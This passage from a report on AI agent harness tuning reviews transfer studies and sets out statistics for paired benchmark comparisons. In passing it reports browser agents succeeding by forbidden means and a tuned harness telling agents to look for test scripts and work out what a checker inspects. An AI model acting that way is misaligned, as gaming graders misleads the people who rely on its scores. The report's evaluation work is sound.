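| Baseline score | – | 81.8% | 87.9% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | +8.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.1 | +5.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | +6.7 | +6.1 | +3.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| FinanceAgent | +16.7 | 0 | +3.0 | +0.7 | 0 |

On the other two benchmarks, the baseline already scored 100% and 94.7%, and none of the harnesses changed either score. Of the 18 external results, eight are gains, nine show no change and one is a small loss.

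Huang and colleagues fairly describe the transfer as positive but selective. They suggest that tuning on long tasks with many tool calls produces habits that transfer better, since the Terminal-Bench harness improved scores on the most benchmarks. But FinanceAgent tasks also take several steps and need tools, and the FinanceAgent harness transferred least, despite the largest gain on its own benchmark. With only three source benchmarks, it's hard to say what caused the difference.

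The gains may also be smaller than they look. The scores on MMMLU and StrongReject move in steps of about 3 points, as they would with a sample of 33 questions, and the two scores on SWE-Bench Pro match 12 and 13 solved tasks out of 17. If those were the sample sizes, nearly all of the larger gains amount to one more correct answer. It is also odd that all three harnesses gain the same amount on StrongReject. That gain could be a single question, or it could come from something the harnesses share, such as the step that adjusts them to each task. The researchers did not test the parts of MemoHarness separately.

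This experiment changed the tasks, subjects and graders, but it barely tested unfamiliar tools. Several of the benchmarks, such as MMMLU and StrongReject, mainly require a written answer. Only SWE-Bench Pro consists of long software tasks, and the only harness that gained there had been tuned on Terminal-Bench, which also involves working with files and commands. MemoHarness also used more input tokens than its Codex baseline on the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks (14.2 million compared with 8.2 million), and the study has no compute-matched baseline.

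### Keeping general and benchmark-specific parts separate

One remedy for a tuned harness that mixes useful methods with facts about one benchmark is to store the two separately and transfer only the methods. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that does this. Before each edit, a language model decides whether the agent could discover the relevant fact while working on a task. If so, the edit goes into a general folder and must not hard-code the fact. For example, a general tool should look up a server's port number instead of assuming one. If the fact is a rule of the grader that the agent could not discover, the edit goes into a folder for that benchmark.

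The search can also look for a component in the wrong folder and move it, or rewrite a general component to check a fact that was previously assumed. When the harness runs on a new benchmark, it loads only the general folder. A planner then chooses which of the available steps to use for each task.

Yu and colleagues tested this on two secure-programming benchmarks. In SecRepoBench, the agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. In BaxBench, it writes the server side of a web application. An attempt succeeds only if the code passes its functional tests and resists known attacks. The researchers tuned a harness on each benchmark and ran it on the other with Gemini 3.6 Flash. They did the same with Meta-Harness, which does not separate the parts.

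| Harness | Tuned on SecRepoBench, run on BaxBench | Tuned on BaxBench, run on SecRepoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, not tuned | 42.9% | 46.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Harmony Harness | 57.1% | 70.0% |

Harmony Harness gained 14.2 and 23.3 points on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Its native gains were 30.0 points on SecRepoBench and 25.0 on BaxBench, which gives transfer ratios of 0.47 and 0.93. The native gains were measured on the same tasks used in the search, so the winner's curse probably inflates them, and the true ratios may be somewhat higher.

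Meta-Harness scored below the original harness in both directions of transfer. Averaged over three runs, the first loss is only about one task out of 28, and the second is about three out of 30. The second loss is more convincing because the rates of working code and secure code also fell, by 16.7 and 13.4 points respectively.

Yu and colleagues credit the separation of general and specific parts for the difference. It probably helped, but the two methods differ in other ways. Harmony Harness also has a planner, which alone raised the average score from 58.3% to 76.7% in a separate comparison on held-out SecRepoBench tasks. The tuned harness also averaged about 63,000 tokens per task on BaxBench, roughly twice as many as the original. Running the same harness on the new benchmark with and without its benchmark-specific folder would test the separation more directly.

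The tools hardly changed in these tests, because the harness included its own functions for building software, running commands and editing files. The kind of program, some of the programming languages, and the grader's tests and attacks did change. Yu and colleagues also ran their BaxBench harness on CWEval, where each task is to write a single function. It scored 87.4%, compared with 73.1% for the same model in Claude Code. That difference combines the effect of tuning with any other difference between the two harnesses, so it doesn't isolate the gain from tuning, which a transfer test needs to measure.

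### From Terminal-Bench to SWE-bench Verified

The same problem affects a widely applicable-looking result from Salesforce. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, keep a whole population of harnesses and try to combine versions that solve different tasks. A new version can join the search only if it improves on its parent overall without losing more than a small amount on tasks the parent could solve. With GPT-5.5, the tuned harness scored 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 75.5% for Salesforce's original harness. (The tuned agent ran at high reasoning effort and the original at the default setting, so the comparison may not be entirely clean.)

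The researchers then ran the Terminal-Bench harness unchanged on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. The harness solved 421 (84.2%), compared with 80.8% for a reference harness. But the reference was a separate harness for fixing code, not the original version of the tuned one. The model apparently also changed, from GPT-5.5 during the search to Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

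The experiment is good evidence that the tuned harness works well on another coding benchmark with another model. It doesn't show how much, if any, of the 7.7-point native gain carried over, because these figures don't include the original harness's score in the same setup. Running the original harness with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 500 issues would provide that score. The DarwinX researchers also tested transfer in only one direction. During a search on SWE-bench Verified, their system could detect whether an agent had finished but not whether its fix worked, so they had no sound way to tune a harness there.

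The search added seven skills to the harness. They cover working out what a task requires, using real tool results and checking the finished work, and none contains knowledge of a particular subject. They could therefore help in many environments, although the researchers did not test the skills individually.

Another DarwinX experiment tuned a browser harness on 300 invented tasks judged by a language model, then tested it on 1,260 other tasks judged by programs. When the researchers counted any success by forbidden means as a failure, GPT-5.5 scored 43.5% with the original harness and 93.0% with the tuned one. Without that correction, it scored 53.0% and 94.4%. The gain clearly did not come only from fitting the harness to the language model's judgments. But the search and the final test used the same ten web applications and the same browser tools. The harness could have improved because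 it was tuned to how those applications work, so this large gain is little evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar site.

### A small lead that disappears with more attempts

A harness can look better or worse than its baseline depending on how many attempts each one gets. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, studied this using pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If the agent makes n attempts at each of N tasks and solves task i on cᵢ of them, the estimate is

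pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50% for any k. An agent that solves every task 40% of the time scores lower at pass@1 but close to 100% at pass@64.

Kim and colleagues' study is the only main one that tested somebody else's method, Meta-Harness. They used it to tune a single harness on three text-classification tasks: diagnosing diseases from symptoms, naming the criminal charges in legal cases, and predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions. They then moved the harness to three new datasets for labeling financial terms (FiNER), emotions (GoEmotions) and banking queries (Banking77). The model was GPT-OSS-20B, and both harnesses received labeled examples from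 each new dataset. The tasks involved no tools, so only the subject and the set of labels changed.

At pass@1, the tuned harness scored slightly higher than the original on FiNER and GoEmotions but not on Banking77. With two attempts per question, the original scored higher on FiNER and GoEmotions. At 64 attempts, the tuned harness trailed on all three datasets, by 6.0, 8.0 and 11.3 points.

A rule in the harness code may explain why. The harness chooses a prompt based on the number and length of the labels, and if there are at least 30 short ones, the prompt allows several labels in one answer. This suits legal cases, which can involve more than one charge. Banking77 also has many short labels, but each query has exactly one correct label. When a customer wrote about needing a new card and living in the United States, the agent gave two labels, "order_physical_card" and "country_support",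 and the grader accepted only the second. The rule never names a dataset, so a search for copied text would not find it, but it relies on an assumption that held for the native tasks and failed on a new one.

The drop at 64 attempts may have another cause. The original harness draws a fresh sample of examples for every attempt, so its answers vary somewhat. The tuned harness searches for the most relevant information, so its attempts may resemble one another more. That would lower pass@64 without making any single answer worse. A user who cannot recognize the correct answer among 64 gets little benefit from a high pass@64, but a developer who collects successful attempts for further training might care about it a lot. The reversal at two attempts is a more serious warning than the drop at 64, because it shows how slight the original leads were.

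### What kinds of learned content carry over

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) studied agents that learn only from their mistakes. The agents started without any experience and worked through tasks they had consistently failed before. They could keep notes, revise a document of skills, or update their harness's guidance, but they did not see the correct answers or the grader's verdicts. The study covered ten models and four benchmarks of household tasks, customer service, shopping and web use.

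The lessons often helped an agent when it retried the task they came from. On other tasks from the same benchmark, they brought little lasting improvement and sometimes lowered the score. Extending the training to 800 household tasks did not help.

Some of the lessons were wrong. One agent turned the sensible observation that it should go back before starting a new search into a rule to always go back from a results page. When Qwen3.5-27B kept notes on customer-service tasks, 53% of the updates the researchers reviewed blamed the wrong cause for the failure. When the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, the agents fixed more of their original failures in all five combinations of model, method and benchmark, but in four of the five, held-out scores were still no better than with no experience. According to the study, even the correct lessons were too closely tied to the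 steps and conditions of the tasks they came from.

Agents that learned from successful attempts did considerably better than agents that learned from failures, even when the latter could also see the grader's feedback or explore the environment further. An agent can see from a successful attempt how a whole procedure fits together, but it can learn from a failure at most what to avoid. However, the successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three trial runs, and the failures came from tasks it had failed in all three, so the two groups practiced on tasks of very different difficulty. This could explain some of the gap.

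Failures may still be useful for tuning a harness, despite the poor results. GRASP starts from failures too, and its libraries carried over between the two versions of MedAgentBench. But its writer is also given successful attempts, its classifier is given the expected answers, and the program tests every edit before accepting it.

To check whether the testing explains GRASP's results, Moll and colleagues added the same test to five other methods. With one proposed edit at a time, all five improved on familiar MedAgentBench tasks, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but none improved on held-out types of task, where the average change was −0.1. Testing edits on familiar tasks can evidently select edits that help only on those tasks. GRASP's library reached 56.3% on the held-out types, compared with 8.7% for no library. The researchers credit the library's small size (five skills on average) and the writer's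 ability to change or delete old skills, whereas several of the other methods keep adding text. GRASP's advantage did not appear on MedAgentBench-v2, where it did about as well as other methods on held-out types with gpt-oss-120b and lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 83.6% to 67.0%. A short, well-tested library seems to be a sensible design, but it doesn't guarantee transfer even when the tools stay the same.

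The content of the library may matter more than its size. The harmful content in these studies includes a calling convention, a rule based on the number of labels, and lessons tied to one task's conditions. The most promising content is instructions for the agent to find out how the environment works and to check its output. Harmony Harness tries to separate the two kinds according to what the agent can discover for itself. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) instead sorts what an agent has learned by function, into four parts: plans and checks for the whole task, advice for particular situations, instructions for particular tools, and reusable scripts. In an analysis of 500 widely used skill packages, 96.8% mixed at least two of these.

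The method raised scores by an average of 7.6 points across six benchmarks, three models and two harnesses, and it beat three rival methods in all 36 combinations. Those scores come from held-out tasks in the same benchmarks that supplied the training attempts, so they show only that the four-part design works on familiar benchmarks. The plans and checks will probably carry over to new tools better than the tool instructions and scripts. Because the parts are stored separately, a tester can check this by loading one at a time on a benchmark with different tools and measuring the gain from each.

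## What a limited transfer result can and cannot show

Many published gains and losses on external benchmarks are differences of only a few tasks. Before interpreting such a result, a tester needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. Even if a gain is too large to be chance, something other than a better design may have caused it. A gain small enough to be chance may still be real.

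### Comparing two agents task by task

When both agents attempt the same tasks, the tester can compare them one task at a time, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Suppose that out of n tasks, the new agent solves b that the baseline fails, and the baseline solves c that the new agent fails. Then

d = (b − c) / n

q = (b + c) / n

where d is the gain, written as a fraction, and q is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. Each task contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the difference. The average square of these values is q, and the square of their average is d², so the variance of the measured gain is approximately

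(q − d²) / n

With q = 0.20, d = 0.05 and n = 100, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 4.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8.7 points, in each direction. A measured gain of 5 points on 100 tasks is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14.

To detect a real gain of size d, the tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

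The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. For a 5-point gain with q = 0.20, the required sample is about 620 tasks. If the agents solve 30% and 35% of the tasks, treating their results as separate samples would require about 1,370.

Kotawala (2026) warns in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that testers can end up with half the tasks they need if they apply the usual correction for pairing to the output of a calculator meant for unpaired comparisons. In Kotawala's example, three of five tools and formulas led to 515 tasks instead of the required 1,028.

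The next table applies the sample-size formula to benchmarks that appear often in transfer studies. It gives the smallest gain that a test with one run per task would detect 80% of the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | If agents disagree on 10% | If agents disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 9.0 points | 12.7 points |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 278 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
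| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

In the Surge AI study, for example, the 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is above both thresholds, while the 2.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is far below them. A true gain below the threshold can still reach significance with some luck, but the measured gain will then tend to be too large.

The disagreement rate matters because a change that affects few tasks is easier to measure. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, treats a 3.0-point gain from one technique as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions. With the first technique, the two versions disagreed on only 2.5–7.5% of questions. A transfer study should therefore report b and c as well as the gain.

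With very few disagreements, these approximations fail and the tester should use an exact test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss. Even if every disagreement favors the new agent, it takes six to reach significance, because five out of five would favor the same agent by chance 6.25% of the time (counting both directions). *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this test to comparisons on 60 tasks, where six disagreements amount to 10 points. In a comparison of that size, a change that fixed 5% of tasks would be detected only 7.9% of the time. By the paper's calculation, 157 tasks would give 80% power. This is far fewer than 620 because the calculation assumes the change never breaks a task the agent could already do.

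All these figures depend on the tasks being independent. Tasks from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so WebArena's 812 tasks from 241 templates give less information than 812 unrelated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping. On a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, the clustered errors were about three times as large as the ordinary ones.

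### Repeated runs and repeated training

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (how randomly the model picks its next word) ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

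Two runs of Qwen3-32B diverged after 93 identical tokens, even though the temperature was zero, which in theory removes the randomness. One continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched more widely and solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change how well an agent performs. In one harness, it reduced DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

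Averaging over several runs works better. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. But these estimates are for repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, and the gain might differ on other tasks. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about transfer are usually about the wider population, so their margin of error has to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

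To estimate the uncertainty in a comparison of two agents, the tester can calculate the share of runs in which each agent solved each task, subtract one share from the other, and measure how much these differences vary across tasks. Ten runs of 100 tasks do not count as 1,000 tasks. In Miller's 198-question example, increasing the runs from one to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, an unlimited number of runs would only reduce it to 6.6.

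Even so, averaging is often worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation between answers usually exceeded variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

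Training adds another source of variation. Two agents trained from the same model on the same tasks, but with different random seeds, may transfer differently. Testing one of them on more tasks gives a better estimate of that agent's gain, but not of how much the training method usually helps. For example, if true gains varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run would give the method's average gain only to within about ±6 points, even with unlimited test tasks.

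*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that such variation made many reported improvements in reinforcement learning hard to interpret. Model compression has a similar problem. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compression methods that use a random sample of text to adjust the compressed model. Changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Surge AI's single full training run is therefore better evidence about the agent it produced than about the training method. The same applies to a harness search, which a team should repeat from the beginning before making claims about the search method.

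### A two-phase test on Terminal-Bench

A recent test of harness search shows how much a result can depend on a few runs. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared GEPA, which here edited only the prompt; Meta-Harness, which edited the harness code; and RELAI-VCL, which could edit both and rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. The researchers work at RELAI.ai, which developed RELAI-VCL.

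Each method started from the same harness with GPT-5.5 and had 200 attempts to improve it on 12 hard Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. The researchers then added ten new hard tasks and ran each agent twice on all 22 to get its transfer score. Finally, each method had another 200 attempts to improve its harness on all 22 tasks.

In the transfer test, GEPA's agent passed 24 of 44 trials (22 tasks with two trials each), or 54.5%, and the original harness passed 25, or 56.8%. Wang and colleagues describe this as negative transfer and evidence of overfitting, but the difference is a single trial.

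The transfer score also mixes the 10 new tasks with the 12 old ones. If the trials on the old tasks are the same ones that gave the first-phase scores, subtracting them leaves only the results on the new tasks. The paper gives one such result, 65.0% for RELAI-VCL, and the subtraction reproduces it (13 of 20).

| Harness | Old tasks, of 24 trials | Transfer score, of 44 | New tasks alone, of 20 | After the second search, of 44 |
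|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 30 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 13 | 34 |

On the new tasks alone, GEPA lost 15 points, compared with 2.3 in the published comparison, and Meta-Harness passed one more trial than RELAI-VCL. RELAI-VCL's higher transfer score therefore comes entirely from the tasks it had already practiced on. But none of these differences is reliable. Even if all 20 trials were independent, an unpaired 95% interval for GEPA's loss would be about ±30 points.

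The harnesses give better evidence of overfitting. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase and included lessons for three named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as handling malformed tool calls. RELAI-VCL's edits named no tasks but included instructions to look for test scripts and work out what a checker would inspect. That advice is sensible for many jobs but may be especially useful on Terminal-Bench. The old and new tasks share a terminal and a style of grading, so the new ones are an in-distribution holdout and don't test how the agent performs with unfamiliar tools.

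The paper concludes that gains built up over both phases only when the search itself rejected edits that broke earlier successes. RELAI-VCL was the only method with this rule, but it could also change more parts of the harness than the others, and either difference could explain the result. Running RELAI-VCL without the rule would separate the two explanations. When Moll and colleagues added a similar rule to five other methods, it did not improve average performance on held-out types of task, which is a reason to doubt that the rule explains the gains.

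Meta-Harness's decline in the second phase is also hard to interpret. Every new version did worse than the harness it already had, so keeping the old one would have left the score at 30 trials instead of 26. The researchers have released the harnesses, so another team could run them on more tasks and a different benchmark.

### Other explanations for each outcome

A result that is too large to be due to chance can still have several causes. The main ones depend on whether the external benchmark shows a gain, no change, a loss or mixed results.

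| External result | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | The benchmarks share tools | Score tasks with and without shared tools separately |
| Gain | The new agent makes more attempts or uses more computation | Run a compute-matched baseline |
| Gain | The developers reported only the favorable benchmarks | Compare the results with a list of benchmarks written before the runs |
| No change | Both agents score near 0% or 100% | Use tasks of intermediate difficulty |
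| No change | Gains on some tasks cancel losses on others | Report both kinds of disagreement |
| Loss | The adapter or grader misreads the new agent's output | Read the logs, fix the fault and rescore or rerun both agents |
| Loss | The new agent reaches a step or time limit more often | Raise the limit for both agents |
| Mixed | Some differences are due to chance | Correct for the number of benchmarks and repeat the test on new tasks |
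| Mixed | Only some benchmarks share tools or have room for a gain | Compare gains within groups of similar tasks |

Extra attempts can produce gains that transfer very well. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. A harness that made five attempts and could identify a successful one would therefore gain 18.5 points without being any better at solving the tasks in a single attempt. The same approach could raise scores on many other benchmarks, so a high transfer ratio does not prove that the architecture is better.

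Very hard and very easy tasks can hide a gain. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested how well small sets of tasks reproduce the ranking of agents on a full benchmark. The hardest tasks reproduced it poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.64, because nearly every agent failed them. Tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved reproduced it much better, with a correlation of 0.91. CORE-Bench OOD has the opposite problem, because every agent solved at least 16 of its 19 tasks.

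A tester who selects tasks this way should choose them using other agents' results. If the tester picks tasks that the baseline happened to fail, the baseline will probably do better on a second run by chance. Selection also makes gains look larger. Solving four more tasks adds 4.5 points on the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, but 10.3 points on the 39 tasks of intermediate difficulty that Ndzomga's method selected. A transfer ratio is therefore misleading if the tester selects tasks on only one of the two benchmarks.

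An unchanged score can also hide large changes in which tasks an agent solves. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and found 145 with identical scores. In 128 of these, the two models got different questions right. An agent might similarly improve on tasks with familiar tools and get worse on the rest. But repeated runs of the same agent also differ on some tasks, so the tester should check whether the new agent differs from the baseline more than the baseline's own runs differ from each other.

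Grading faults can change a score by much more than a plausible transfer effect would. In another of Singh's tests, changing only the rule that finds the final answer in a model's output moved its score on grade-school math problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a new agent words its answers differently from the baseline, a strict rule could make a gain look like a loss. The tester can check for this by rescoring the saved outputs of both agents, without running either again.

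Selective reporting is harder for outsiders to detect. If an agent has no real gain on any of five unrelated benchmarks, there is still about a 23% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of benchmarks. With five benchmarks, this raises the number of tasks needed on each from the 620 calculated earlier to about 920. Testers should also report every benchmark they ran, including those added later.

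A significant gain on one benchmark may not differ from a nonsignificant gain on another. For instance, a gain of 10 ± 9 points is significant and a gain of 7 ± 9 is not, but the difference between them is only 3 ± 13. The tester has to calculate an interval for that difference before claiming that a gain transferred to one benchmark but not the other.

### Showing that a gain did not transfer

A result without a significant gain is not evidence of no gain. In the invented example from the start of the report, a new harness gained 20 points on its native benchmark and 3 on an external one. Suppose each benchmark had 100 tasks, and the old and new agents had different outcomes on 30 native tasks and 21 external ones.

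| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Native gain | 20 points | 10 to 30 |
| External gain | 3 points | −6 to 12 |
| Native gain minus external gain | 17 points | 4 to 30 |

The last row is good evidence that the gain was smaller on the external benchmark. But the external gain could plausibly be zero or 10 points, which is half the native gain. Even if the native gain were known to be exactly 20 points, the transfer ratio could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

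To show that a gain is absent for practical purposes, the tester has to decide in advance which gains are too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing this margin on the smallest effect of interest. In the example, the team might decide that an external gain below 5 points, a quarter of the native gain, would not justify the new harness.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of +5 points or more and the other to rule out −5 points or less. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. Here the interval runs from −4.5 to 10.5, so the team has not shown that there is a gain, or that any gain is too small to matter.

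A conclusive test would need many more tasks. Singh gives the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × q / m²

where m is the margin and the true effect is zero. With q = 0.20 and m = 0.05, this gives 495 tasks. That is enough for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 5 points or more, which may be all the team needs. Ruling out a loss of that size as well requires both tests to succeed, and with 495 tasks they would do so only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 685 tasks, so Singh's formula is too optimistic for the two-sided claim it is meant for. If the true gain is 2 or 3 points instead of zero, ruling out 5 takes more tasks still.

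A team has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it can always find one wide enough to fit its data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, and describes them only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence. Setting a margin in advance is still rare in some fields. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none used a margin set in advance.

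With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles in English and Korean and found significant differences between the languages for four models. All were below 5 points, well within the benchmark's margin of ±10. An external gain could also be real but too small to justify a more complicated harness.

### Predicting rankings and predicting scores

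It is easy to confuse the claim that the new agent still beats the old one on an external benchmark with the claim that it keeps a certain share of its gain. Only the second claim depends on how large the difference between the agents is.

Ndzomga's study shows how evidence for the two can diverge. It covers 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Ndzomga used some agents' results to choose a small set of tasks and to fit an equation that predicts an agent's full score from its results on those tasks, then tested the predictions on the remaining agents. The table gives the average results using the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark.

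| Agents left out | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All agents with one harness | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order is perfect. An R² of 1 means that the predicted scores are perfect, and an R² of 0 means that they are no better than giving every agent the average score. With an unfamiliar harness, the predicted order stayed largely correct, but the predicted scores became less accurate. On the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, R² was below zero even though the rank correlation was above 0.90. This can happen if, for example, every agent with the new harness scores 10 points lower than predicted, since that leaves their order unchanged.

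The unfamiliar harness may not be the main cause of the worse predictions. R² was even lower when Ndzomga left out a random fifth of the agents, although many of their harnesses also appeared among the remaining agents. With fewer agents to learn from and small test groups, score predictions may be unreliable whichever harness the agents use.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports a similar pattern without a change to an unfamiliar harness. It describes an attempt to reuse old results in repeated tests of a data-analysis agent at Meta, for questions whose outcomes rarely changed. Rerunning only a fifth of the questions gave estimated scores that were off by 7.4 points on average but had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the full results.

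Both studies used part of a benchmark to predict results on the whole benchmark, so they do not show that rankings carry over to different tasks and tools. They also ranked many agents or versions at once, which included easy comparisons between strong and weak ones. In Ndzomga's test with unfamiliar harnesses, about one pair in ten was ranked in the wrong order. Agents with similar scores are the most likely to be ranked wrongly, and an old and a new version of the same agent often have similar scores.

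In a transfer test, the first claim to make is that the new agent is better than the old one, and this is justified only if the whole interval for the external gain is above zero. For example, an interval of 1 to 15 points supports the claim that the new agent is better on that benchmark, but it doesn't support a precise transfer ratio. With a native gain of 20 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.75.

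### Wording a modest claim

A modest claim gives both gains with their intervals, identifies what the team tested, and mentions the checks that bear on other explanations. If the team in the invented example had measured its native gain on held-out tasks and carried out the checks described above, it could write:

The model solved 20 percentage points more of the held-out native tasks with the new harness than with the old one (95% interval: 10 to 30). On an external benchmark with different tools, it solved 3 points more (−6 to 12). With each harness, the model attempted 100 tasks once on each benchmark, with the same token budget, and the team found no adapter faults in the logs. Before the test, the team set 5 points as the smallest external gain worth having, and the results neither establish nor rule out a gain of that size. The team ran the harness search once and tested one model,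 so the results apply to this harness with this model and not to the search method in general.
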